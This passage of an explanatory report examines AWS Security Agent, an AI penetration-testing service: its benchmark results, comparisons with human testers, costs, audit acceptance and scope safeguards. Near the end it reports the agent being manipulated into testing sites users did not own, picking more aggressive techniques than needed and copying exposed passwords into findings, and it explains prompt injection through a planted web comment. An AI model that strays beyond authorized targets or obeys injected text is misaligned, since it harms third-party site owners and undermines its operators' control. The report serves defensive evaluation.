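The 65% score may also partly reflect what the model learned about these vulnerabilities in training. They became public in May and June 2024, and CVE-Bench appeared in March 2025, so training data from late 2024 could include the CVE entries but not the benchmark. Security Agent's workers can also search the US vulnerability database during a test, and AWS does not say whether it switched this off for the benchmark.

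How much an agent benefits from memory is uncertain. *BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark built from real bug bounties, reports 192 runs in which an agent looking for a flaw mentioned a CVE number. The agents, which used models from early 2025, named the right number in 49 runs but succeeded in only three of those, and in all three the task description had contained the number. In the HT Mega case, the agent recalled where the flaw was and how to exploit it, which helps much more than knowing a CVE number.

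Forty applications is also a small sample. Each accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the score, and if one treats the 40 as a random sample of similar applications, 26 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 78%. AWS doesn't state how many attempts the agent had at each application.

For a company testing its own code, the 80% and 65% results are more relevant than the 92.5%. When AWS announced general availability in March, it gave only the 92.5% as evidence that the agent can "discover and validate real-world vulnerabilities." It did not mention the grader, which had helped the agent validate its findings in that setting.

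### Variation between runs

A simple calculation shows why AWS's advice to run the same test several times could help.

Suppose each run has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw, independent of the other runs. The chance that two runs both miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one finds it 84% of the time. The chance that three runs all miss it is 0.064, so at least one finds it about 94% of the time.

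Some flaws do behave roughly like this. Wiz Research and Irregular found three challenges that agents solved in only 30% to 60% of runs. In one, the weakness was a folder named "uploads" that anyone on the internet could open. The agents made up a new list of folder names to try in each run and succeeded if it included "uploads", so another attempt gave them another chance.

A different challenge required searching the public history of code on GitHub, the code-hosting site, for leaked passwords. The agents never looked outside the target website, and no run solved it. More runs of the same agent would probably have failed the same way.

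How much repeated runs help depends on how many flaws the agent finds only some of the time. Fan and colleagues ran a simple agent 16 times on each CVE-Bench application in the zero-day setting, where the agent gets no description of the flaw. With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, the agent broke into an average of 13.0% of the applications in one run, 14.7% over four runs and 15.0% over all 16. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success on every application, 16 runs would have broken into about 89% of them. Instead, the agent nearly always broke into a few applications and never into the rest. Repetition helped more when the agent had a description of the flaw, raising the success rate from 16.9% to 27.5%.

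Letting the agent rewrite its own instructions and tools after each failure raised the zero-day result to 25% within the same limit of 16 attempts. Security Agent is a much stronger system than the one tested, but a customer who plans to pay for three runs may get better results by changing something between them, such as adding documents or an account with a different role.

Combining runs also combines their false findings. If three runs each produce two false findings that the others don't, the team has six to investigate.

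### Agents against human testers

Benchmarks cannot show how an agent compares with a professional on a live system. The best-known attempt to compare the two is a study by Lin and colleagues, from Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan AI. They invited ten professionals to attack a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines, and paid each of them $2,000 for up to ten hours of active work. The researchers then had several AI agents attack the same networks, including ARTEMIS, which they had built. Like Security Agent, ARTEMIS has a swarm of specialized agents and a separate component that checks their findings.

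The researchers scored each valid finding for its severity and for how technically difficult it was to find and exploit. The table shows some of Lin and colleagues' results.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
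| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, but it was less reliable than most of them. Eight of the ten submitted no invalid findings, while two of ARTEMIS's 11 were wrong. The version using GPT-5 got five of its 11 wrong, even though it had the same checking component. The choice of model evidently has a large effect on false positives, so it is a drawback here too that AWS hasn't said which models it uses.

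ARTEMIS also missed things that people found easily. Eight of the ten professionals discovered that they could take control of Windows machines through TinyPilot, a tool for operating a computer remotely from a web page. ARTEMIS, which had trouble with graphical interfaces, reported some minor faults in TinyPilot's settings and moved on. The researchers later gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found all four at least once, so it seems to have had more trouble noticing weaknesses than exploiting them.

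The same limitation helped ARTEMIS in another case. An old server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers would not open its page, and the professionals gave up. ARTEMIS, working from the command line, set its tool to ignore the problem and got in.

The comparison has several limitations. Most penetration tests last a week or two, longer than this one, which leaves more time for patient work that people may do better. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Ten professionals are too few for firm statistics, and the team that built the winning agent also designed the scoring system. That system rewarded difficult exploits, but a customer might care more about an easy one that exposes the payroll.

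Wiz Research and Irregular report a case in which an agent did worse than a human. While investigating a real break-in, they gave the agent three folders that an earlier scan had found on a server. The agent tried sophisticated attacks on those folders for about an hour, taking some 500 actions, and found nothing. A human investigator then took about five minutes to run a broader scan with 350,000 possible folder names, find the control page of a messaging program, and log in with "guest" as both user name and password. The comparison was not quite fair, because the investigator had watched the agent fail and the three folders had narrowed the agent's search. But Security Agent's later stages also work from what its scanners have found, so it could fail in a similar way.

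These trials used models from 2025. The research organization RAND has since compared newer agents with people, and *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the AI available in April 2026 put offensive skills within reach of far more people than 2025 models did. The older studies probably understate what a current agent can find, but they are more useful as a guide to the kinds of mistakes to look for.

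### What outsiders have found with Security Agent

AWS says on its features page that tests of Security Agent on hundreds of applications showed "high precision and recall matching human penetration testers". Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of real weaknesses that a tester reports. AWS publishes no figure for either. Recall is especially hard to measure on a real application, because nobody has a complete list of its weaknesses. But AWS also states in its user guide that Security Agent "is not a professional penetration testing service" and suggests that professionals review its findings.

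Hands-on tests by outsiders are few and small. Besides the planted password, the test of the quiz application in *I ran AWS Security Agent's full pipeline on my personal project* produced five findings rated high, seven medium, two low and two informational. The article doesn't report how many of these were correct.

Nolan reports that a penetration test at CodeLink produced 23 findings, one critical and five high-severity, in a system that the team had already reviewed and felt confident about. The agent also found a loophole that the team had planted in its test environment. After human review, some findings turned out not to matter, though Nolan does not say how many. Others were genuine problems that the team's manual process had missed. CodeLink is an AWS partner and so has a commercial interest in the product, but Nolan is fairly open about the product's faults.

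Both tests show that Security Agent can find real weaknesses, including planted ones. Each test had only one planted flaw, which is too few to estimate how much the agent misses. During the preview, DeathsPirate (2025) posted a less favorable table that listed 42 findings for a rival product, Shinobi, and 17 for Security Agent. The table is weak evidence because it doesn't include the target or the method.

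Two customers quoted in AWS's launch post are more enthusiastic. Abdul Al-Kibbe of Scout24, a German online property marketplace company, says the agent beat traditional dynamic scanning and found a critical flaw, open to attack from the internet, that other approaches had missed. Travis Allen of the health technology company Bamboo Health says it found problems that no other tool had, including some that the company would typically not see even from human testing teams.

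AWS chose these statements, and they include no counts of false positives or missed flaws. They are still quite believable, because a new tester often finds something new. According to Lin and colleagues, the ten professionals in the ARTEMIS study found 49 different vulnerabilities in total, most of which were each found by only one or two people. Almost any competent tester added to that group could have truthfully claimed to find what others had missed. The statements are good evidence that Security Agent is worth adding to a company's existing tests, but much weaker evidence that it could replace them.

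*Aikido vs XBOW*, by Frelas, describes a more informative test, which the security consultancy Doyensec ran on two competing AI testing products, Aikido's and XBOW's, but not on Security Agent. The test used two real applications picked at random from a pool of 442. Both products had the same login details and price tier, and two researchers checked every finding by hand. Aikido commissioned the test and published the result, in which its own product found 58% more vulnerabilities than XBOW's.

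## How long a penetration test takes and what it costs, from set-up to repair

AWS claims that Security Agent makes penetration testing much faster, but the timelines it gives vary. In its launch post, AWS says the agent shortens the testing timeline "from weeks to days" and later says it delivers results "within hours instead of weeks". Swami Sivasubramanian, AWS's vice president for agentic AI, wrote "weeks to hours" in another launch post and attributed the claim to customers and partners who had used the preview.

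| Wording | Where it appears | What it seems to time |
|---|---|---|
| "Weeks to days" | AWS launch post | The whole testing timeline |
| "Hours instead of weeks" | AWS launch post | The wait for findings and suggested repairs |
| "Weeks to hours" | Sivasubramanian's post | Testing "timelines", without further detail |
| "Hours instead of days" | AWS launch post | Reviewing and merging a suggested repair |

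AWS doesn't define when any of these periods starts or ends. Its descriptions could all be true, since a run may take hours while the work around it takes days. A penetration test involves booking, set-up, the run, human review of the findings, repair and a retest, and the agent shortens some stages far more than others.

### Booking and set-up

A company that wants a human tester has to find one, agree on terms and wait until the tester is free. According to AWS, companies usually schedule manual tests once a year or once a quarter. In AWS's example, a company with a new payment feature can delay the release until its next scheduled test, which may be weeks or months away, or release the feature untested. With Security Agent, a customer can start a test at any time and run up to five at once per account.

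How often a company tests probably matters more than how long each test takes. Suppose a company tests an application once a year, and new flaws appear at random times. On average, a flaw then exists for six months before the next test. Shortening the test from two weeks to one day brings the results forward by 13 days, but testing every month cuts the average wait from six months to about two weeks. To get that benefit, the company has to run and pay for 12 tests a year.

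Set-up takes more work. AWS requires an administrator to prove that the company owns the domain and to prepare a role (a set of AWS permissions) for the agent to use. If the application is on a private network, somebody also has to choose where in the network the agent will run and check that it can reach its target. The person creating the test then enters the addresses, test accounts and documents described earlier. A human tester would need much of the same information. Customers can save the configuration and reuse it, so later tests are quicker to start.

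AWS says customers can start a test "in minutes", which is plausible for a second test, but the first can take much longer to set up. AWS advises customers to test a pre-production copy of their application, and a company without a realistic copy has to build one. Mistakes in the settings also cause delays, and the developer of the quiz application lost two and a half hours because of one missing address.

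Some versions of the claim that AWS has cut penetration testing from weeks to hours may compare different amounts of work. In ITPro's *AWS says ‘frontier agents’ are here*, David Yanacek of AWS makes the claim after saying that testing takes "a lot of setup and execution". The "weeks" seem to include set-up, while the "hours" are consistent with the run alone.

### The run, and what customers report

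According to AWS's user guide, most runs finish within 16 hours, and the time depends on the size of the application and the risk types the customer selects. The examples on AWS's pricing page take about 1 hour, 4 hours and 9.5 hours. A 16-hour run that starts at 5 p.m. finishes at 9 the next morning, so the team may lose almost no working time.

A manual test usually lasts a week or two, so "weeks to hours" is believable for this stage. A 16-hour run is about 95% shorter than two calendar weeks (336 hours), but only 80% shorter than the 80 hours a human tester works in that time.

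Three customers say the agent shortens testing. Muhammad Furqan Habibi, an engineer at the Japanese company HENNGE, says in a testimonial published by AWS that it reduces "the typical testing duration by more than 90%". Erik Giberti of SmugMug told AWS that tests finish in hours rather than days, at a fraction of the cost of manual testing. Computer Weekly's *AWS targets vulnerable code with security agent* (2025) also carries his statement. An AWS news roundup (2026) reports that teams at LG CNS, a South Korean IT services company, estimate that testing is over 50% faster and costs about 30% less.

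AWS published all three statements without giving a method, the number of tests or the exact length of the earlier tests. They support the general claim that the agent saves time, but they are too vague a basis for predicting how much time another company would save.

HENNGE's 90% reduction and LG CNS's 50% could differ because they cover different parts of the process. Suppose a company spends five days on a manual test and four more on reviewing and writing up the results. If an agent does the test in half a day, testing time falls by 90%, but the whole process falls from nine days to four and a half, a 50% reduction.

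LG CNS may instead have used "50% faster" to mean that a team completes three tests in the time it used to need for two, which would reduce the time per test by only a third.

### Reviewing the findings

After the run, someone has to read the findings, decide which matter and pass them to the right developers. Security Agent speeds up part of this work by hiding findings it could not confirm and supplying evidence for the rest. In March, AWS (2026) added PDF reports with a summary, the scope and method of the test, and the details of each finding. Users can filter the reports by severity, confidence and other criteria. A human tester would spend part of the engagement writing such a report.

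People still have to judge the findings. CodeLink's test, described in the previous section, produced 23, some of which turned out not to matter. If an engineer needs 30 minutes for each, reviewing all 23 takes eleven and a half hours, about a day and a half of work. If a team counts review as part of the test, "weeks to days" is therefore more realistic than "weeks to hours".

### Repairing the weaknesses

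AWS says in its launch post that after a conventional test ends with a report, developers take weeks or months to work out and release the repairs. Security Agent can draft the repair. If the customer has connected a GitHub repository and turned on automatic remediation, the agent can also open a pull request with the changed code. A developer then reviews and merges the change.

In August 2026, AWS extended this feature to code that customers keep in Amazon S3, its file storage service. S3 has no pull requests, so the agent attaches the changes to the finding as a file, and a developer downloads and applies them.

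AWS says developers can merge these repairs "in hours instead of days", but the team also has to test and release them. A missing check on one page may need only one new line of code, while a change to how the whole application handles permissions needs much more testing because it could lock out legitimate users. AWS gives no figure in the post for how many of the suggested repairs work or how many of them developers accept, so the time saved here is hard to estimate.

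AWS also warns that anyone who can read the repository may be able to see the pull requests. A pull request that repairs a weakness also shows where it is, so a company with a widely shared repository needs to release the repair quickly.

A fast test doesn't help a company that ignores the results. *Shift left or fall behind*, an article on AWS's community site re:Post, cites a report by the security vendor Checkmarx in which 81% of organizations knowingly released vulnerable code to meet deadlines. A ready-made repair might have helped these organizations more than another test, since they already knew their code was vulnerable.

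### Retesting a repair

Since August, customers have been able to retest individual findings without repeating the whole penetration test. The agent logs in to the application and repeats the steps that originally confirmed the weakness. It doesn't look for new weaknesses or test other parts of the application. AWS charges nothing for the first three retests of each finding, and bills later ones by the time they take.

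A retest marks the finding as "Active" if the agent reproduced the weakness and "Resolved" if it did not. AWS's announcement explains "Resolved" as "fix confirmed". AWS's *Revalidate penetration test findings* defines it more carefully, as meaning that the agent "could not reproduce the vulnerability during revalidation".

The difference matters when a repair is incomplete. Suppose a developer responds to the invoice flaw described earlier by adding the missing check to the invoice page, but forgets a second page that downloads the same invoices as PDFs. The agent repeats its original steps, fails to open another customer's invoice and marks the finding as resolved, even though anyone who tries the second page can still get the invoices.

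AWS recommends a full test after broad changes to an application. After a small repair, a developer can search the code for other places that might have the same mistake, which costs much less than a full test.

### How AWS calculates the price

AWS charges $50 per task-hour and measures the time by the second. Because Security Agent works on several tasks at once, a customer usually pays for more hours than the run lasts. If four tasks run in parallel for six hours, the customer waits 6 hours and pays for 24 task-hours:

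4 tasks × 6 hours × $50 = $1,200

AWS says in the launch post that an average test takes about 24 task-hours and that a test "and remediation" typically costs $1,200. The pricing page gives three examples in more detail. The table adds the average number of tasks that must have run at once.

| Application | Length of run | Task-hours | Average tasks in parallel | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New API | About 1 hour | 3.46 | 3.5 | $173.13 |
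| Online shop | 4 hours | 24 | 6 | $1,200.00 |
| Complex enterprise service | 9.5 hours | 31.26 | 3.3 | $1,562.92 |

A run's length is a poor guide to its price. The enterprise test takes more than twice as long as the online shop test but costs only 30% more, because it runs fewer tasks at once.

Some tests can also cost much more than the average. If nine tests use 16 task-hours each and a tenth uses 96, the average is 24 task-hours, but the tenth test costs $4,800. AWS's sample bills range from $400 for a small web application to $2,400 for a large enterprise application, and AWS describes them as illustrations, not guarantees.

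According to AWS's current billing guide, customers can request a free estimate before a test starts, although the actual bill may be higher or lower. They can also limit the cost with the cap on task-hours described earlier. A cap of 20 task-hours, one of the preset options, keeps the bill to $1,000, but a test of average length would reach it before finishing. A customer who stops a run by hand still pays for the work done up to that point.

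Each month of the two-month free trial includes up to 400 task-hours, enough for about 16 average tests. New customers can use the trial to find out how many task-hours their own applications need.

### Savings compared with manual tests

AWS says some customers saved "up to 70–90%" compared with manual testing. If the agent's test costs $1,200, the manual test would have cost $4,000 at a 70% saving and $12,000 at a 90% saving.

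Other evidence suggests that many manual tests cost more than that. The article on AWS re:Post puts them at "tens of thousands of dollars" each, and $1,200 would be 94% less than the price of a $20,000 test. But the article appears on AWS's own site, and AWS has an interest in making manual testing look expensive.

The ARTEMIS study in the previous section allows a rough independent comparison. Its $2,000 fee works out at $200 an hour for a professional who worked the full ten hours. At that rate, one tester working full time for a week or two would cost $8,000 to $16,000, and a $1,200 test would save 85% to 93%. But a fee for taking part in a study is not a market price. Consultancies also charge for planning and reporting, and their rates vary widely.

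AWS's range is therefore plausible for the price of a single test. AWS doesn't explain how these customers calculated their savings, or whether they counted their own employees' work. If employees spend 20 hours on set-up and review, and their time costs $100 an hour, the $1,200 test costs $3,200 in total. Costs like these might explain why LG CNS estimated a saving of only about 30%.

A company can spend more on testing even if each test costs less. If it replaces one $12,000 manual test a year with a $1,200 test every month, it pays $14,400 a year, or 20% more. The more frequent testing may well be worth the extra money for an application that changes every week.

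### Testing every release

Some companies may want to test even more often, whenever their software changes. Many use a continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline, which automatically builds, tests and releases new versions of their code.

Security Agent appears to work with these pipelines, although an older, evidently outdated FAQ in the AWS user guide says that it does not and that customers cannot schedule runs. The current billing guide includes "continuous pentest runs" among the services AWS charges for and refers customers to instructions for starting tests from a pipeline. Pulumi, which makes software for setting up cloud services, documents a setting for automatic runs, and InfoQ's *AWS Continuum to Enable Agentic Code Security for Enterprises* describes pipeline testing as an existing feature.

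Fully testing every release would often be too slow and expensive. At $1,200 per test, a company that releases software on 260 working days a year would pay $312,000 a year, and its developers would wait hours for each set of results. It could instead limit daily tests to the pages and risk types that a change affects, and run a full test once a month.

### How Continuum handles a backlog

More frequent testing also produces more findings to fix. When AWS launched Continuum, it argued that AI models had made vulnerabilities faster and cheaper to find, and that the harder work was deciding which ones mattered, proving them and fixing them. AWS built Continuum for code vulnerabilities, which is separate from the penetration testing service, to do this work.

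The service collects findings from the customer's existing security tools and adds the results of its own scan. According to SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Continuum to find and fix code vulnerabilities at machine speed* (2026), it then ranks the findings by considering whether the affected component is deployed and reachable, whether it is part of a production system, and how much an attack would harm the business. To do this, the service builds what AWS calls a security graph, a map that connects the code to the systems, permissions and networks around it.

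Suppose a scanner finds the same flaw in a company's payment page and in an internal tool that nobody uses anymore. The two findings might have the same CVSS score, but Continuum should put the payment page first, because customers use it and attackers can reach it.

The service next tries to exploit the flaw in a sandbox. If the attack works, Continuum can first apply a mitigation, a quick change that blocks the attack without correcting the code. For example, a new firewall rule could reject the kind of request that the attack needs. Continuum can then prepare a lasting repair, which goes through the customer's usual review and release process.

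Mitigations can cause problems, since a firewall rule that blocks attackers may also block customers. AWS describes the mitigations as reversible, but SiliconANGLE, describing the changes in general, mentions ways to undo them only "where feasible".

Customers decide how much of this happens without human approval. Continuum starts in "learn mode", in which it explains its recommendations and a person decides what to do. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AWS Unveils 'Continuum,' an AI-Powered Vulnerability Management Platform*, customers can later switch to "enforce mode", which automates more repairs within the categories and risk levels they define. A cautious company might allow automatic firewall rules on its test systems but require approval for any change to production.

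The system that confirmed the flaw also checks the patch, according to SiliconANGLE. This check should catch a patch that fails to stop the original attack, but it may miss one that leaves another route open, as in the invoice example, or breaks a legitimate feature. Customers therefore still need their own tests and reviewers.

AWS prices this service differently from penetration testing. The customer pays a monthly fee based on the amount of code, starting at $200 per million lines, plus $10 for each unit of AI work. In AWS's smallest example, a team with one million lines of code and 100 vulnerabilities pays $1,200 a month. In its largest, a company with 100 million lines and 10,000 vulnerabilities pays $218,200, of which $200,000 is for the AI work. A company with relatively little code but a large backlog of vulnerabilities could therefore get a very high first bill.

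There is little public evidence of how much time the service saves. In a testimonial AWS published, Mike Johnson, security chief at the electric-vehicle maker Rivian, says Continuum shortens the "timeline to fix serious vulnerabilities", but he gives no figures.

### What auditors accept

Some companies buy penetration tests because a customer, an auditor or an industry standard requires them. AWS markets Security Agent's reports partly for this purpose. It says that customers can give the reports to external auditors, and that the reports include "compliance mappings", which link the results to the requirements of particular standards. An auditor may still not accept the test, even if the report is well organized.

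AWS says that Security Agent is not a professional penetration testing service, as quoted in the previous section, and this is a reason for caution. AWS recommends using the agent during development, when it is too early or impractical to hire professionals, or when the software needs testing too often for professionals to do it.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that handle payment card data. Version 4.0.1, published in 2024, requires a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change. The tester can be an employee or an outsider, but must be qualified and independent of the people who run the systems. The company must fix the exploitable weaknesses and test again to verify the repairs.

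Security Agent could help with several of these requirements, especially tests after changes and retests after repairs. It cannot meet all of them alone, because PCI DSS also requires network tests, while the agent tests web applications and APIs.

The requirement for a qualified tester is a further difficulty. The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, described a penetration test in its 2017 guidance as a manual process that may include automated tools. A company that submitted only an agent's report would struggle to show that its test fits this description. It would have a stronger case if a qualified tester planned the work, used the agent as one of several tools, and checked and extended the results.

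SOC 2, an audit framework that many software companies use to reassure customers, is more flexible. Its criteria list penetration testing as one way to evaluate security but do not require it. An auditor may accept an agent's report as part of the evidence, though a customer whose contract calls for a test by an independent firm can still insist on one.

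## How the Security Agent is kept to authorized targets

A penetration test uses the same techniques as a criminal attack, but with the target owner's permission. When Security Agent opens another customer's invoice in its user's own online shop, it is doing what the user paid for. Sending the same request to a competitor's shop without permission would usually be a crime under laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990. It would also break AWS's Acceptable Use Policy, which forbids customers to use AWS services to violate the security of any network, device or application.

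AWS therefore limits where the agent can go and what it can do there. Some limits are ordinary code, such as a network filter that rejects requests to certain addresses. Code can have bugs, but it applies the same rule whatever the model outputs. Other limits are instructions to the model. A model usually follows its instructions, but it can misinterpret them, or text on a web page can cause it to violate them.

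| Safeguard | What it should prevent | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of domain ownership | Tests of other people's sites | Code |
| Network block | Requests to addresses the customer has not listed | Code |
| Traffic limits | Overloading the application | Code |
| Visit-only services | Attacks on outside login or payment providers | The agent's instructions |
| Low-impact attacks | Needless damage | The agent's instructions |
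| Excluded paths | Tests of dangerous pages | Not specified by AWS |
| Dedicated test accounts | Use of real people's access | The application's own permissions |
| Live logs and stop button | A harmful test running on | A person who is watching |
| Termination for abuse | Continued unauthorized testing | AWS's monitoring |

### Proof of ownership

A customer has to verify each domain before testing it. AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* describes two methods for public sites. The customer can add an AWS-generated text record to the domain's entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of site names, or put a file containing a code from AWS at a fixed location on the web server. Someone who doesn't control the site normally can't do either. For an application on a private network, AWS instead checks that the domain name leads to a private address.

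Someone with permission to test a site, such as a consultancy working for a client, may not be able to edit its records or files. They can ask AWS to verify the domain manually, but have to explain why they are authorized.

These checks establish control of a domain, but not permission to attack every system behind it. Verifying example.com by either public method also covers billing.example.com and every other subdomain. If a supplier runs the billing pages on its own servers, a user could start testing them without the supplier's agreement. AWS makes customers responsible for ensuring that they are authorized to test every system the test may affect. A company with many suppliers should check who runs each subdomain before anyone enters it as a target.

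### Where the agent may go

During a test, the network blocks requests to any address that the customer has not listed. This is probably the most useful safeguard against the agent leaving the customer's site, because it works even if the agent doesn't detect that it has left. It can also interfere with a legitimate test, as the quiz application's developer found.

Outside services that the agent needs to visit, such as a login provider, have weaker protection, because the network has to let requests through to them for the agent to log in. AWS states in its set-up instructions that the agent does not test these services, but in its security advice it says only that the agent "is not instructed to perform security testing" on them. If that is the only safeguard, the login provider is relying on the model to stick to its task. AWS also warns that the agent may send test data, including passwords,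 to these services. Customers therefore have good reason to give the agent access to as few of them as possible.

Customers can also exclude paths on their own site, such as a page that deletes accounts, but AWS doesn't specify whether the network blocks these paths or the agent is only told to avoid them. Customers who set up tests from their own software can write rules that allow or deny traffic to particular URL patterns, according to AWS's *NetworkTrafficRule*.

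Excluding a path doesn't exclude other routes to the same result. If the application can also delete accounts through a second page that nobody listed, the agent may find that page, because it looks for this sort of oversight.

### What the agent may do there

AWS instructs the agent to prove a weakness with as little impact as possible. For example, if the agent finds that it can insert commands into a database, it can prove this without changing any data by retrieving the database's version number instead of deleting a table.

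This instruction does not always work. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) reports that the security researcher Richard Fan noticed that the agent occasionally chose more aggressive techniques than it needed. AWS also warns that the agent's tools, which come from the security-testing software collection Kali Linux, may change data or settings.

AWS lets customers exclude risk types such as denial of service (making a site unavailable), file deletion and database modification. Excluding them seems sensible for a fragile application, although AWS doesn't promise that this will stop the agent from deleting a file while testing for something else.

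Traffic limits are stricter, because code enforces them. AWS caps the number of calls the agent can make to an endpoint and uses controls to detect unexpected traffic patterns. It does not publish the caps, and customers can't set their own. A server that can handle only a few requests per second might therefore be overloaded even if the agent stays within AWS's limits. The cap on task-hours doesn't prevent this, because it limits total work rather than speed.

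AWS also advises customers to create new accounts for the test, with only the permissions the test needs. If the agent logs in as an ordinary test customer, the application should stop it from changing other customers' orders. But the test is partly meant to check whether the application enforces such limits. If the agent finds a flaw in the permissions, the account no longer limits what it can do, so the data within reach also needs to be expendable.

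### Watching and stopping a test

Customers cannot review the agent's plan in advance, so they have to supervise the agent during the run, using the live logs and the stop button. いわさ found that the logs in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, were more detailed than those in Security Agent's own web application. The CloudWatch logs included the agent's reasoning and the full text of the code it wrote.

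A stop button only helps if someone notices the problem in time. Many runs last for hours, with several workers acting at once, and few teams will have an engineer reading the logs the whole time. The logs are probably more useful afterward, for working out what happened. AWS CloudTrail, which AWS recommends for monitoring the agent, separately records which users and accounts made each call to AWS and when, so a company can find out which employee started an unauthorized test.

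The company's own security staff may also mistake the test for a real attack. AWS says to expect extra traffic and possibly alarms. According to AWS's *NetworkTrafficConfig*, customers can label each web request in the test with custom headers. Security staff who know the label can recognize the test quickly.

AWS also monitors the agent for attempts to reach addresses outside the target. If AWS detects abuse, such as an attempt to test a third party's site, it terminates every penetration test running in that customer's account.

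### Why AWS advises testing outside production

A test can do harm even when all of these limits work as intended. Suppose the agent checks whether a shop accepts orders for a negative number of items. It sends 200 small orders at a modest rate to a page it has permission to test. The warehouse software treats them as real and changes its stock levels. The limits don't prevent this because none of them detects how an order affects the business.

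AWS acknowledges that such "unintentional or non-obvious business logic interactions" remain possible and recommends testing a pre-production copy of the application. The copy should contain no live customer data, and its passwords should not work on production systems.

The copy also needs to be separate from the real services around it. A copy still connected to the company's email system can send messages to real customers. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments*, written for companies that test their own AI agents, recommends replacing such services with mock versions where possible. Testing on a copy is somewhat less realistic, since the copy may not have the same protections as the live site.

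Using made-up data also keeps people who receive the agent's report from seeing real passwords. Fan built a vulnerable application that exposed its users' passwords, and the agent copied the passwords into its findings without hiding them.

### A reported failure, and the advice that followed

In March 2026, Fan reported that users could get the agent to test websites they did not own. The security newsletter tl;dr sec reported that Fan had found five vulnerabilities in Security Agent, one of which had not yet been fixed.

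IANS, a security research and advisory firm, asked security practitioners on its faculty what companies should learn from this. They mainly recommended putting the limits outside the model, "where it cannot talk its way past them", as George Gerchow puts it. They did not advise against AI penetration testing.

A network block keeps the agent on target even under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. For example, someone might post a comment on the customer's site telling any AI agent to test a different site next. If the agent's only protection is an instruction to stay on target, the model has to decide which instruction to follow. With a network block, the request to the other site fails whatever the model decides. The faculty advise companies to assume that such attacks will happen and to ask the vendor how the agent handles them. They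 also want the system to confirm ownership again before every new target and action, and to stop if a redirect or untrusted text leads the agent elsewhere.

The faculty also recommend treating a penetration testing agent as a highly privileged account, like an administrator's, because it may hold passwords, source code and a list of unfixed vulnerabilities. They suggest giving it credentials only when it needs them, restricting its outgoing connections and keeping an emergency way to shut it down.

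A separate problem in September supports this advice. AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) disclosed that flaws in two add-on tools for Security Agent might have let remote attackers obtain a customer's private source code and any credentials stored in it. AWS has fixed both tools, but customers need to install the new versions and check that they own the storage the tools use.

The faculty also recommend human approval for high-impact steps. Security Agent doesn't seem to offer this during a run, since AWS's settings for creating a test don't include an approval step. Customers can partly make up for this by running two tests. The first could exclude database modification and file deletion, and the second could cover only those risks, after a person has checked the backups and approved it.

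### Who is responsible for harm

AWS's standard terms put most of the responsibility on the customer. Under the Customer Agreement, last updated on June 1, 2026, customers are responsible for all activity in their accounts, even activity they did not authorize, except to the extent that AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. The Service Terms also require customers to make sure their use of AWS's AI services complies with the law.

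AWS provides its services "as is" and limits its liability to the amount the customer paid, in the 12 months before the problem arose, for the service that caused it. If a company has paid $1,200 for a single test, and the test does $50,000 of damage to its database, the company could recover at most $1,200 from AWS under the agreement. It could not recover lost profits or the value of the lost data, unless the law in its country overrides these terms. If a company had used only the free trial, its limit could be zero because it would have paid nothing.

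The terms require the customer to defend AWS and cover its losses if the owner of a wrongly tested site sues AWS over the customer's use of the agent. The $1,200 limit does not apply to this obligation.

Liability is less clear if a bug in AWS's own safeguards lets the agent leave its authorized target. The customer could argue that AWS had breached the agreement, but AWS does not promise in these terms that the service will be free of errors, so a breach might be hard to prove. The owner of the damaged site has not signed the agreement and is not bound by its limits. A court could hold the customer, AWS or both responsible. IANS therefore advises companies to settle responsibilities with the vendor in writing before they use an agent. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms than the standard ones.

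In August, AWS added Security Agent to the AI services whose output it will defend against intellectual property claims, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. This protection could help a customer if the agent's suggested fix copied someone else's code, but it does not cover damage from a test.

### What the owner of a wrongly tested site can do

The owner may not know at first that Security Agent is involved, because the traffic looks like any other attack from an AWS address. Anyone, AWS customer or not, can report it to AWS's Trust & Safety team through an online form or by email. AWS's ordinary support staff cannot help with abuse reports. According to AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs*, a report should include the dates and times with the time zone, the addresses the traffic came from, the addresses or domains it targeted, and extracts from the logs. The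 owner should save the logs early, since many systems delete them after a few weeks.

AWS then contacts the customer responsible. If the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours, AWS may block the resources involved or suspend the account. But AWS gives no deadline for resolving a report, so the owner may want to block the source addresses in the meantime.

AWS will not tell the owner who the customer is. Government authorities can request customer information through a separate process, so an owner who wants to identify the tester will probably need to go to the police or a lawyer. Fan concluded that site owners can do little to defend themselves against unauthorized AI testing and depend heavily on the vendors' safeguards. Owners can still fix security weaknesses in their sites, which protects them from agents as well as other attackers.

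## How the DevOps Agent investigates an incident

Zenchef makes software that restaurants use to manage reservations, tables and payments. Its customers ran into a problem during a company hackathon. Most of the engineers were busy and the monitoring tools showed nothing significant, so the team pasted a description of the problem into DevOps Agent. According to AWS, the agent ruled out authentication (the checks on who a user is), then checked recent deployments and traced the fault to a misconfigured access permission on a server. The investigation took 20 to 30 minutes.

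AWS describes the case in only one paragraph, but its documentation and engineering posts cover the stages of an investigation in more detail.

### The trigger

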